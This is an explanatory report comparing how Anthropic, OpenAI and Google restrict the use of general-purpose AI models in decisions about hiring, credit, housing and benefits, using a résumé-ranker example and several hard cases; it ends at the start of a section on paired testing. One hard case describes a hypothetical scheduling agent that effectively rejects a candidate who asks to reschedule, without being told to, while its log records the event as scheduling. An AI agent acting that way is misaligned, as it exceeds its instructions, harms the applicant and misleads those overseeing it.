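# Usage restrictions on general-purpose AI models in decisions about jobs, credit, housing and benefits

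## How a general-purpose model comes to judge an applicant

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can carry out many different tasks because it was trained on a very wide range of text and not for one job. The same model can translate a letter, write code, summarise a contract or compare a résumé with a job description. Developers, the companies that train such models and offer them to others, include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Some of their contract terms limit the use of a model in consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect a person's access to work, credit, housing, insurance, education, public benefits or similar goods.

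Employers, lenders and landlords used formulas and software to sort applicants long before general-purpose models existed, and discrimination law already applies when they do. The sorting may now depend on a company that built its model without any particular employer, job or applicant in mind.

Does a usage restriction in a developer's contract change what happens to an applicant two or three companies away? And will liability change these restrictions? If courts and legislatures make developers pay for unlawful decisions, developers might tighten their restrictions, monitor their customers more closely, or allow their models to be used in decisions about applicants only by customers that they or an outside body have checked.

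### A résumé ranker and the people around it

Suppose a software vendor wants to sell a résumé ranker. It pays a developer for each use of an existing model rather than training its own, and writes a program that sends the model one request per application. Each request contains the vendor's standing instructions (compare this résumé with this job description, return a score from 0 to 100 and two sentences of explanation), the job description, and the text of one résumé. The model returns the score and explanation, and the vendor's program sorts the applications by score and displays the list.

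An employer (the deployer) buys the ranker and runs 1,000 applications for one job through it. The employer's recruiter opens the top 100. The other 900 applicants are rejected without anyone at the employer looking at their résumés.

The model rejected no one in this story. It produced 1,000 numbers. The rejections came from the vendor's sort order together with the employer's choice to stop at 100, and that makes it hard to say afterwards who decided. Each party also has only a partial view:

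| Party | What it sees | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The text of each request, if requests pass through its servers; seldom the cut-off or the outcome | The model's training, the contract terms, the vendor's account |
| Vendor | The instructions, the résumés and the scores; hiring results only if the employer shares them | The choice of model, the instructions, the display of the list, its contract with the employer |
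| Deployer | The ranked list, the explanations, and any résumé that its staff open | The job description, the cut-off, any human review, the final decision |
| Applicant | Their own application and the reply | The contents of the résumé |

Human review, in the deployer's row, means that a person who can change the model's output examines it before it takes effect. The recruiter in the example may well review the top 100 applicants very carefully, but that doesn't help the other 900.

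The other areas have the same structure. In lending, a vendor's program sends the model an applicant's bank statements, and the lender receives a recommendation to approve or refuse. In rental housing, a screening company has the model turn credit, criminal, income and eviction records into the kind of score or recommendation that owners already receive from older tools, according to *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In public benefits, an agency's contractor has the model compare a claim with the eligibility rules and mark it for payment, refusal or further enquiry.

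### Why a credit score does not raise the same problem

A conventional credit score also reduces a person to a number, but the organisation that builds it knows what the number is for. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European Central Bank supervisors held with 13 banks using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, the banks mainly used models based on decision trees, which sort applicants through a sequence of conditions such as income and past repayment. They had generally built their models in house, and none let a model keep learning after deployment. The sample is small, and the supervisors warn against generalising from it, but it illustrates the older arrangement, in which a bank chooses the purpose and the inputs, can compare the scores with actual repayment, and answers to a supervisor for the result.

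The résumé ranker splits those roles between a vendor and a developer. The vendor chose hiring as the purpose but cannot examine how the developer trained the model. The developer did not pick the criteria and has no record of which past hires turned out well. *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, raised the same concern about banks, whose generative AI often comes from a small number of outside providers and rests on general-purpose models that are "not fully transparent to users". The developer also cannot see into the customer's business.

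Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. A vendor can therefore run the ranker on its own machines without sending the developer any requests, and the developer sees nothing. Of the 30 developers examined in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), 12 released the weights of their main models openly.

Even a developer that receives every request cannot tell from a request to score a résumé how the score will be used. The request looks the same whether the score goes to a careful recruiter, a job-seeker improving a draft, or a program that sends out rejections automatically. The applicant is affected most by what happens to the score after the model returns it.

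Regulators and companies also disagree about who should answer for the result. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) drew on 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. Among regulators, 38% placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, which is the deployer, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case, and they were more than twice as likely as regulators to favour shared accountability. A developer that writes a restriction assuming its customers accept the risk as theirs may therefore be mistaken.

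### Usage policy, behaviour policy, model card and law

A developer's usage policy, which many companies call an acceptable use policy, binds customers by contract because the developer includes it in the terms of service or the model's licence. The developer can punish a breach by limiting a customer's requests or closing the account. Klyman counted 127 distinct prohibited uses across the 30 policies as they stood in April 2024. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, and that of Writer, a smaller company, had 14. Twenty-one policies listed discrimination among prohibited content, but a ban on generating discriminatory content is different from a rule about ranking job applicants. In the running example, the vendor has accepted the usage policy. The employer has accepted it only if its contract with the vendor includes it, and the applicant is a party to neither contract.

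A model behaviour policy governs the model's answers, not the user's conduct. Developers implement it through training, for instance by having people rate answers and making the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly, or through a separate filter that checks outputs before the user receives them. Such a policy can build part of the usage policy into the model, but the two never match completely. Klyman points out that many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate impolite text. Usage policies can also cover conduct that a model behaviour policy cannot control. Training can make a model refuse an instruction to mark down older applicants, but it cannot stop an employer from reading only the top 100 applications.

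Model cards are descriptions. A developer publishes one alongside a model to set out its intended uses and the uses it considers out of scope. The card is not an enforceable contract, and licences and terms of service do not generally refer to it. If a card lists employment screening as out of scope and the vendor builds the ranker anyway, the vendor has ignored advice but broken no promise. (The advice might still matter later, as evidence of what the vendor knew.)

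A law binds people whether or not they agreed to it. The US Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in renting on grounds of race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, familial status or disability, and a software contract does not exempt a landlord from it. A developer's usage policy may forbid uses that the law permits, and a vendor may comply with every term of that policy while its customer breaks the law. The same sentence has very different force in a model card and in a usage policy, so anyone judging a restriction has to check which document contains it.

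### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes between two wrongs, and the ranker could be involved in either.

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. It would occur if the employer had the vendor add an instruction to score applicants over 50 lower. It would also occur, in the plain sense of the words, if the model scored the same résumé lower under a name that suggests a different ethnic group. This could happen without anyone writing the preference down, and proving why a model gave a particular score is harder than presenting a manager's email as evidence.

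A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Suppose the ranker deducts points for gaps in employment. The deduction does not mention sex, but women will lose more points than men if more of them have taken time off to raise children. If such gaps are also poor predictors of who will do the job well, the employer will struggle to justify the deduction. This can happen without anyone intending it, and detecting it requires comparing results across many applicants, usually starting with the rate at which each group gets through.

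The distinction matters when designing a restriction. A developer may catch an explicit instruction about age in the text of a request, but it is much less likely to notice a pattern spread over 1,000 separate scores, particularly if it does not know the applicants' sex or race or the cut-off. GAO notes that an executive order of April 2025 told US federal agencies to repeal or amend their rules to the extent that those rules contemplate disparate-impact liability. An order to agencies does not repeal a statute, so disparate impact remains relevant to private lawsuits and state law.

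### How often models decide, and how often they draft

Adoption figures can be hard to interpret because most surveys use the term "AI", which covers chatbots, keyword filters and decision trees. The surveys also tend to group models used to make decisions about people with models used to draft or summarise for human decision-makers.

The most reliable figures on hiring come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, by SHRM, the professional association for human resources. SHRM surveyed its panel of US practitioners in December 2025 and found that 39% worked in organisations that used AI in human resources and 27% in organisations that used it for recruiting. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used AI somewhere in human resources. Most of the uses were routine, such as extracting details from résumés, scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements. But *The Real Impact of AI in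 HR* (House, 2026), which describes the same research, also lists two common uses that match what the ranker in the example does, résumé screening and candidate matching.

Companies that sell résumé services report much higher numbers. Resume Genius polled 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members and found that 87% used AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% used it to screen résumés. Who answered may explain part of the difference from SHRM's 27%, since a manager can paste a résumé into a chatbot even if the human resources department hasn't adopted an AI tool.

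Polls disagree on whether AI rejects applicants by itself. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,000 US human resources employees polled in March 2026 said AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them. That poll is the basis of MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026). But CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes another Resume Genius poll, in which only 6% said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, while 19% said it screened some out under rules set by people. A further survey, reported by HR Dive, is more consistent with the 65% figure, since only 26% required human oversight for every rejection.

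The 6% and 65% figures cannot both describe the same practice, and the gap most likely comes from differences in wording. An application form that turns away everyone without a work permit does "automatically reject" people, but few managers would describe it as AI deciding with little review. Neither figure covers language models alone, so the share of employers that let one reject applicants without anyone seeing their applications remains unknown.

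The evidence on lending is better, and it suggests that lenders use language models mostly for drafting and older models for scoring. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 63% of financial firms used internal workflows built on external foundation models (another name for general-purpose models), and 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. The second figure covers AI of any kind, so it doesn't show that half of firms use general-purpose models in lending decisions. The European Banking Authority's factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes. The most common uses were detecting fraud, helping call-centre staff, and answering or guiding customers. The factsheet lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses of AI in general,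 but not among those of general-purpose models. Machado likewise found generative AI spreading through banks' IT operations, document analysis and customer support.

A model that only drafts documents can still influence the decision. IACPM and McKinsey (2025) studied credit portfolio managers and found that institutions were prioritising generative AI that supports underwriting by synthesising material and drafting the credit memo. If the memo leaves out a borrower's second income, a loan officer who relies on it will decide on the wrong facts, even though the model recommended nothing. Zest AI, which sells lending software, commissioned a survey of 106 US lenders in August 2025, in which 67% had completed generative AI strategies or would implement them by 2026. This figure is less useful here because such a strategy might involve an underwriting tool or a chatbot that answers questions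 about opening hours.

Digital screening is common in rental housing, but the role of language models in it is unclear. Avail (2026), which sells software to small landlords, surveyed 4,055 of them and found that 65.2% screened tenants with digital tools, including ordinary online credit checks. The AI uses it singled out were advice on landlord-tenant problems and local rules (21.2%), drafting notices or leases (14.7%) and writing property descriptions (11.2%). AI use across the industry is rising quickly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 56% of US real estate and rental workers used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026, up from 42% a year earlier. BSM's *AI on the Rise* reports that the share of property managers using any kind of AI tool rose from 21% in late 2023 to 45% in mid-2025. Both figures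 cover every task from marketing to maintenance.

None of these surveys covers the agencies that decide claims for public benefits. GAO came closest by interviewing ten public housing agencies, which administer subsidised homes and rent vouchers. It chose them for their expertise or their use of the technology, and cautions that they do not represent other housing agencies. These sources therefore provide no adoption rate for benefits work on which to base a restriction, whether the models decide claims or summarise them.

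## Choosing the rule and the decisions it covers

Developers wrote their usage policies without good figures on how often models are used to make decisions about people. Each had to choose what kind of rule to impose and which decisions it would cover, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since revised their choices.

A developer has four broad options. It can ban automated decisions in areas such as hiring and credit. It can let its model contribute to those decisions on certain conditions, usually that a person reviews the output and that the applicant learns AI played a part. It can prohibit only discrimination, which lets customers automate the decisions as long as they do not disadvantage a protected group. Or it can leave the subject out of its policy and rely on a general clause requiring customers to obey the law.

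The employer in the résumé-ranker example rejected 900 of 1,000 applicants without anyone opening their résumés. A ban on automated decisions or a requirement for human review forbids this. A rule against discrimination permits it unless the scores disadvantage a protected group. A policy with no rule on the subject permits it wherever local law does.

A ban on *automated* decisions and a condition of human review therefore overlap more than their names suggest, because both forbid decisions in which no person takes a real part. Once a person does take a real part, the ban requires nothing more, whereas the condition can specify who that person must be and what the applicant must be told.

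A developer could also ban any use of the model to assess applicants, with or without human review. The vendor could then not sell the ranker at all. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a ban this wide for criminal justice, where customers may not use its Claude models to make or suggest decisions about arrest, prosecution or sentencing. The policy has no such ban for hiring, credit, housing or benefits.

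### Anthropic's move from a ban to a condition

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect on 15 September 2023, included two relevant bans among its prohibited business uses. One covered automated decisions about people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for financial products. The other covered automated decisions about employability, other employment matters and eligibility for housing, including leases and home loans. Neither ban mentioned public benefits. Anthropic did not define "automated", so a vendor that supplied scores to a recruiter could argue that the ban did not apply because the recruiter made the decision.

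Businesses that used Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice had different obligations under the same policy. A qualified professional had to review the content before any consumer received it, and the business had to disclose that it used Anthropic's services.

Nine months later, Anthropic extended this arrangement from advice to decisions about people. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June 2024, dropped the two bans and introduced a list of high-risk uses that included résumé screening, hiring tools, loan approvals and housing eligibility. Customers who used Claude for recommendations or "subjective decisions" that directly affected individuals had to have a qualified professional review them before they became final, and had to disclose their use of Claude to their "customers or end users".

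This both loosened and tightened the policy. A lender could now openly build loan approvals on Claude if a professional checked them. But a vendor that had sold scores to recruiters on the theory that nothing was automated now had to meet both the review and disclosure requirements. The disclosure duty did not extend to job applicants, because the vendor's customer is the employer and its end user is the recruiter. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), which announced these changes, presented them as added requirements for high-risk uses and did not mention the bans that had been removed.

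The next revision narrowed the requirements. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that from 15 September 2025 they would apply when a model's outputs were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". It is unclear whether this covered the ranker. The vendor sells to an employer, a recruiter reads the score, and the applicant receives only a rejection email. One reading is that no output reaches a consumer, so the requirements do not apply, and another is that the rejection counts as a consumer-facing output. Anthropic still gave employment as an example of a high-risk use, which favours the second reading, but a vendor's lawyer could have defended the first.

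The limit could also produce odd results in benefits work. A chatbot that told a claimant she was ineligible would clearly have been consumer-facing, but a back-office system that refused her claim might not have been, even though it did her more harm.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November 2026, removed this uncertainty. The requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a "High-risk AI Recommendation" in any of 11 listed areas, whoever the immediate customer is. Disclosure is now owed to the person who receives the advice or is "the subject of a decision", including a rejected applicant. Public benefits, missing from the 2023 and 2024 lists, have their own entry.

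The change from "decision" to "recommendation" also matters, because the ranker in the example rejected nobody, and its vendor could argue that a rule about decisions didn't apply to it. Anthropic's entry for employment covers "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", so it includes the ranker.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the revisions as intended to clarify existing rules, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, reports the company's position that the duties for high-risk uses have not changed. That is a fair description of what customers must do, since the review and disclosure duties date from 2024. But it is less convincing about which customers must do it, because a vendor that relied on the business-to-business limit in October 2026 could no longer do so by mid-November. Cornelißen also points out that once a duty is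 explicit in the text, a customer or the company's own lawyers can hold a product team to it.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the 2025 and 2026 texts and found that Anthropic had replaced seven broad categories with the 11 areas and dropped automatically generated media content. The list now concentrates on advice to individuals and decisions about them.

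### OpenAI's move from lists of products to "high-stakes actions"

OpenAI began with rules about kinds of application. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the document was called "Use case guidelines" until November 2021, and its early revisions covered topics such as tweet generators, copywriting tools and uses that OpenAI would almost always approve. OpenAI reviewed customers' applications itself until 2022. In October 2022 it adopted what it called an outcomes-based approach, and in February 2023 it merged its rules on use cases with its rules on content and added guidance on industries it considered high risk.

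A list of products is easy to apply when the developer inspects each product. Once customers can launch products without approval, they must apply the rule themselves to products the developer has never heard of. A rule that describes effects on people works better for this than a list.

By July 2025 OpenAI had such a rule for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on websites. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to make automated decisions "without human involvement" in sensitive domains, including credit, employment, housing and essential services. OpenAI's general *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, prohibited "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and listed 13 such areas. "Review" is stricter than "involvement", because a manager who only sets the cut-off score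 is involved in every resulting rejection without reviewing any of them.

In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson compared OpenAI's new clause on professional advice with Anthropic's changes of August 2025 and found that both emphasised human oversight in sensitive or regulated areas.

In the policy text effective 20 November 2026, OpenAI replaced "high-stakes decisions" with "high-stakes actions". The new term still covers decisions, because the policy defines it to include "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps". Unlike the 2025 text, the definition requires that the step materially affect a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests. The policy now introduces its list of areas with "such as", so a customer cannot assume that an unlisted area is exempt.

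The new wording suits agents, which may send an email or submit a form rather than produce a verdict that someone can read. It also covers steps that few people would call decisions, such as submitting a claim to an agency or closing an application as incomplete. OpenAI, like Anthropic, described the new wording as a clarification. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) states that it had "clarified" its requirements for high-stakes uses and that express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply.

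### Google's added words

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) barred customers from "making automated decisions in domains that affect material or individual rights or well-being". Its examples included finance, employment, housing and social welfare, and it made no exception for decisions that a person supervised.

Google put the clause under a heading that prohibited content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead". Read literally, the clause applied only to automated decisions that were also intended to deceive, which would exempt any résumé ranker not meant to deceive. Google is very unlikely to have intended that, but a customer accused of a breach could have argued for that reading.

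Google rewrote its clause on automated decisions and moved it to the section on dangerous and illegal activities in its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which was last modified on 17 December 2024 and is still in force. The clause now applies only in high-risk areas, to automated decisions that are made "without human supervision" and have a material and detrimental effect on individual rights. Google said the revision clarified existing rules and added no new restrictions, according to PPC Land's *Google updates prohibited use policy for generative AI with clearer guidelines* (2024).

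Google's revision introduced no new restriction on automated decisions, and on paper it removed some. The clause no longer covers supervised decisions, or favourable ones, because the impact must be detrimental. Google also dropped "well-being", leaving only "individual rights". Nobody has a right to a particular job or flat, so an employer could argue that a mistaken but lawful rejection harms the applicant's prospects and not her rights. The clause gives employment and housing as examples, which weakens that argument, since there would be little point in naming them if ordinary refusals did not count. Google may always have read the 2023 clause as allowing supervised decisions, in which case its practice did not change, but customers had only the text to go by.

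Google's 2024 policy also dropped a clause on discrimination. The 2023 version prohibited content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people", particularly in relation to protected characteristics, and this was one of the few clauses in any of these policies that fitted disparate impact. The clause remains in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which governs a separate set of models for medical developers and still lists automated decisions under the heading about misleading content. A vendor that uses more than one Google product therefore has to check which policy applies to each.

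### The texts in force

The table compares the general policies of the three developers as they stand in December 2026.

| Developer and date | Hiring | Credit | Housing | Benefits | Type of rule | Duty to tell the applicant | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | "Employment" | "Financial activities and credit" | "Housing" | "Essential government services" | Ban on automating high-stakes actions without human review | None | Case-by-case approval for a specific partner and use; express permissions in a customer's agreement |
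| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | Screening, ranking, hiring, promotion, pay, shifts, evaluation, dismissal | Approval, refusal, amount, rate, limit, credit scores | Approving, refusing or ranking applications; eviction; foreclosure | Eligibility, amount, suspension, termination | Use allowed if a qualified person reviews the recommendation | Yes, but without naming the model or its developer | Listed related workflows; review waived for some favourable decisions; tailored government contracts |
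| Google, 17 December 2024 | "Employment" | "Finance" | "Housing" | "Social welfare" | Ban on harmful automated decisions without human supervision | None | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds; public benefit that outweighs the harm |

OpenAI and Google name areas of life, while Anthropic names acts within them. Naming an area is less likely to leave something out. If an employer uses a model to choose which temporary workers to call back next season, "employment" plainly covers it, whereas under Anthropic's text someone must decide whether it is hiring, ranking or setting shifts. Naming acts makes it easier for users to tell what is covered. A property manager can learn from Anthropic's policy that ranking rental applications is covered even if a person makes the final choice, but would have to guess that from the word "housing".

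Google's term "supervision" seems to be the weakest of the standards, because a person can supervise a process by watching its overall results, while review implies looking at a particular output. OpenAI and Google also do not require the customer to tell an applicant that a model took part. Google does forbid passing off generated content as solely human work to deceive, and OpenAI's agent guidance forbids concealing the role of AI. An employer that sends a standard rejection email without mentioning AI has probably not deceived anyone in that sense, but the applicant has no reason to ask for a correction.

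The developers also keep different amounts of discretion over exceptions. Anthropic publishes most of its exceptions, so a vendor can apply them without asking. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners after considering the proposed use and safeguards, and may attach written terms. Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, a test broad enough to cover almost any proposal from a public body, such as a faster benefits system.

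Anthropic's policy also separately prohibits discrimination, whether or not a person reviews the output. In June 2024 it barred customers from using Claude to "promote" discriminatory practices, a word that fits advocating discrimination better than practising it in hiring. The current text reads "engage in or promote", so it covers an employer that tells the ranker to mark down applicants with foreign names. The practice must still be "on the basis of" a protected attribute, which describes disparate treatment well but is a poor fit for disparate impact, such as the effect of the ranker's deduction for career gaps. The general policies of OpenAI and Google do not specifically mention discrimination in employment or lending, though both prohibit illegal activity.

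A discrimination clause alone would add little to the law in most places. It would give the developer a contractual power to close the account of a customer that discriminates, which is useful if the developer can detect the discrimination. But it would not help an applicant whom the model rejected because it misread a date.

### What Anthropic leaves outside its requirements

A rule that covers recommendations could apply to a large part of office work, so Anthropic excludes tasks that are related to a high-risk recommendation but do not provide one. It excludes general information, such as an explanation of how housing benefit works that does not apply the rules to the reader's case. It also excludes helping someone understand a decision that a qualified person has already given them. Customers may use Claude without review for internal drafting, research and summarising, as long as the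 result is not itself the recommendation.

Two other exclusions need more care. One covers carrying out a decision that a person has already made, or applying a fixed rule "where the model exercises no judgment about the individual". The other covers business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific person. Suppose a landlord asks Claude to design a formula that scores tenants on income and length of employment, and a spreadsheet then applies it. The requirements for high-risk uses do not seem to apply at either stage, because Claude designs the formula without a specific person in view and takes no part in the scoring, even though the formula affects every applicant. The general prohibition on discrimination would still apply.

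Anthropic also waives human review for some recommendations that are "wholly favorable to the individual". The waiver covers paying an insurance claim, approving care a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. It applies only where the law permits, and the duty to disclose remains. Partial approvals, reduced amounts and conditional approvals do not qualify.

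The waiver does not cover hiring, credit or housing. A lender that wants Claude to approve small loans instantly must therefore have a person review each approval, while a benefits agency can let the same model grant claims unattended. Anthropic does not explain the distinction, but there are good reasons for it. Advancing one applicant for a job or a flat usually means passing over another, so no recommendation favours everyone it affects. A loan approval comes with a rate and a debt, and may harm a borrower who cannot afford it. Granting a benefit to an eligible claimant normally takes nothing from the next one.

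The waiver gets claimants their money sooner and lets agency staff concentrate on doubtful cases. But it can also make delays more common for one group than another. If a model recommends immediate payment for 80% of eligible claimants in one group and 60% in another, members of the second group are twice as likely to have to wait, even if reviewers correct every mistake in the remaining claims. An agency that checked only final outcomes would miss this disparity.

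The meaning of "wholly favorable" is also unclear. If a claimant requests $900 a month and the model recommends $700, a person has to review the recommendation. But many agencies calculate the amount themselves, so there may be no requested figure to compare it with. If a claimant entitled to $1,100 is granted $900, the shortfall may go unnoticed. Overpayment causes a different problem, because the agency may later demand the money back. A careful drafter would define "wholly favorable" as granting the claimant's full entitlement, and would limit the agency's ability to recover overpayments that no person had checked.

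### Four hard cases

Suppose the vendor's model summarises each résumé in five lines instead of scoring it, and the recruiter reads all 1,000 summaries but none of the résumés. A person now makes every decision. Anthropic's exclusion for internal summarising seems to apply, and under Google's policy the model has not decided anything. OpenAI's definition comes closest to covering the summary, as one of the "other steps" that can materially affect someone's interests, but the recruiter examines the output before acting on it.

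She cannot examine what a summary leaves out. If the model omits an evening-school qualification from 40 summaries, those 40 applicants look unqualified and nothing on the screen suggests otherwise. A credit memo that omits a borrower's second income has the same defect. If the summary ends with a phrase such as "limited relevant experience", the model is appraising the candidate, and Anthropic's word "screening" arguably applies. Yet choosing which five facts to keep is also a form of appraisal. A developer could cover such summaries by applying its requirements whenever a decision-maker relies on a model's output in place of the original document, but the rule would then also apply to a great deal of harmless office work.

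In the next case, the model does not decide which applicants to accept. A landlord requires a gross monthly income of at least three times the rent, which is $4,500 for a $1,500 flat. The vendor's program sends each applicant's payslip to a model, which returns one income figure, and the program rejects anyone below the threshold. One payslip shows $4,800 before tax and $3,700 after tax. The model returns $3,700, so the program rejects an applicant who meets the landlord's requirement.

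The three policies probably give different answers. Anthropic's exclusion for fixed rules seems to apply, at least to a simple payslip, because the landlord fixed the rule and the model only copied out a figure. For a self-employed applicant with irregular deposits, the model must work out which deposits count as income, and that is a judgment about the individual. Google's clause covers content that "makes automated decisions", but here the model produces only a number, and the system that uses the number makes the decision. OpenAI's wording is the clearest, because the customer is using OpenAI's service to automate a refusal of housing that nobody reviews, whichever component applied the threshold.

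OpenAI's rule is better for this applicant. The exclusion for fixed rules is based on the assumption that errors come from judgment, but here a sound rule is applied to an incorrect fact. The exclusion also removes the duty to disclose, so she doesn't learn that a model read her payslip and has no reason to suspect a mistake. A developer that wants to exempt fixed rules could require the deployer to show applicants the extracted facts and let them correct any errors before the rule runs.

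Agents make it harder to tell when a decision is made. An agent is a model that can use tools such as email and a calendar over many steps with little supervision. If a recruiter tells one to fill six interview slots with the best candidates and decline the rest, all three policies apply, because the agent has chosen whom to reject. If the recruiter has picked the six and the agent only sends the emails, Anthropic's exclusion for carrying out a person's decision applies. An OpenAI customer can say that a person reviewed the choice, although OpenAI's policy does not specify whether someone must also review the sending.

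Suppose one of the six asks to move her interview because of a medical appointment. The agent finds no free slot and replies that the company cannot proceed. This reply is in effect a rejection, possibly in breach of disability law, even though no one told the agent to reject anybody and its log may record the event as scheduling. OpenAI's word "actions" covers the email whether or not a scheduling reply counts as a decision. Anthropic's "rejecting" also covers it once someone recognises the reply as a rejection, and Anthropic makes customers responsible for what their agents do through connected tools. In practice, the vendor would need to build an agent that can offer another time but cannot end an application.

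OpenAI's wording may also cover more than OpenAI intended. A job-seeker's own agent might decline interview invitations or submit 200 applications that the job-seeker never reads. Those are submissions and actions in employment, and they materially affect the user's own interests, so a literal reading would require human review. Such rules are ordinarily meant to protect people from decisions that others make about them, and a drafter could limit this one to actions that affect someone other than the user. But that limit would exclude users whose own agents make serious mistakes, and they need protection too.

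In the last case, a vendor has a model read interview answers and rate each candidate's conscientiousness and sociability, and a trained psychologist reviews every rating. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions allows this because a person reviews the output. But the same policy has a separate list of things for which customers may "never" use its services. That list includes "evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behavior, personal traits", and conscientiousness is a personal trait by any normal definition.

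Human review does not excuse a breach of the second rule, and consent doesn't seem to either. The entries in the same list on facial recognition databases and on using someone's likeness apply only without the person's consent, but the entry on personal traits has no such qualification. Since a customer must obey both rules, the personality assessment appears to be prohibited unless OpenAI approves an exception, as it already was under the 2025 version. It is unclear where the prohibition ends. "Five years of Java experience" is presumably not a personal trait, but "works well under pressure" may be, and recruiters often look for it. Read broadly, the clause prohibits much of what the employment rule allows. A narrower reading, limited to social scoring and guesses about sensitive characteristics, would fit the examples OpenAI gives in brackets, but those examples also include "profiling",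 a broad term.

Anthropic, by contrast, prohibits scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent", a qualification its 2023 and 2024 policies did not include. A vendor that informs candidates could therefore offer the personality assessment, subject to the usual review and disclosure. If the product inferred emotions from a candidate's face or voice during the interview, Anthropic's policy would prohibit it except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI has a similar ban for workplaces and schools.

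### A ban compared with a condition

The argument for a ban is that human review protects an applicant only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the model, and employers have an incentive to keep reviews short. If a recruiter needs three minutes to check a résumé against its score, reviewing all 1,000 takes 50 hours, while reviewing the top 100 takes five. An employer that reviews everyone loses most of the time it bought the ranker to save. One that wants to keep the saving will be tempted to treat a glance at the ranked list as review, and it is unclear from Anthropic's text whether the "recommendation" that a person must review is the whole list or each applicant's place in it. Under a ban on using the model to assess applicants, such a glance could not count as compliance.

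That wider ban is also easier to enforce, because a developer can detect a request to score a résumé but has to trust the employer's word that a person reviewed the score. A ban limited to *automated* decisions, like Anthropic's in 2023, is no easier to enforce than a condition requiring review, because the developer would need the same information about the employer's office to know whether a decision was automated. Much of the intuitive appeal of a "ban" applies only to the wider kind, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not adopted for hiring as a whole.

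One objection to a ban is that the employer, which still has 1,000 applications and one recruiter, may switch to a keyword filter, another company's model or an open-weight model on its own servers. The applicant may then be no better off, and she loses the disclosure that the developer could have required as a condition of use. The ban keeps the developer's own model out of the rejection, which may matter to the developer but doesn't help her. This objection is stronger when the substitutes are good. If only a few developers offer models that can do the job, a ban by those few would have a real effect. It probably would not in résumé screening, where older software already sorts applicants.

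A ban also prevents uses that help applicants. A model might notice relevant experience that a keyword filter would miss, or complete a benefits claim in minutes when it would otherwise wait for weeks. Anthropic accepted a similar argument about political content in 2025. It explained that users had found its blanket restrictions hindered legitimate policy research and civic education, and that it would prohibit deceptive and disruptive uses instead. Anthropic gave no comparable explanation in the announcement that accompanied the end of its employment, housing and credit bans, so it is unclear whether it had found them harmful, unenforceable or bad for business.

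Another advantage of a condition is that it can assign responsibility. Anthropic's text requires a reviewer who has the training or experience to evaluate the output and the authority to change it, and who remains responsible for what the deployer decides. An applicant who complains can ask who the reviewer was. A ban creates no such role because it assumes the model isn't used for these decisions.

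The choice between requiring human review and banning a use depends heavily on whether the reviewer can check the output against anything. A property manager can compare an income figure with the payslip, and a caseworker can compare a benefits recommendation with the eligibility rules. Requiring review makes sense in both cases, provided that someone pays for the reviewer's time. A psychologist who receives a conscientiousness rating inferred from a few interview answers has much less to check it against, and can do little more than agree or substitute a guess. Review adds little protection for outputs like this, so a ban is easier to defend, even one as blunt as OpenAI's on classifying people by personal traits.

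## Testing how a model treats applicants

A recruiter who checks one score against one résumé can catch a misread date, but she can't see that the same résumé would have scored four points higher under another name, or that the ranker puts fewer women than men above the cut-off. Finding either problem requires a test across many applications. A paired test checks for disparate treatment by changing the group an applicant seems to belong to and keeping the rest of the file the same. An outcome test checks for disparate impact by counting how many real applicants from each group got through. A ranker can pass either test and fail the other.

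### The paired test

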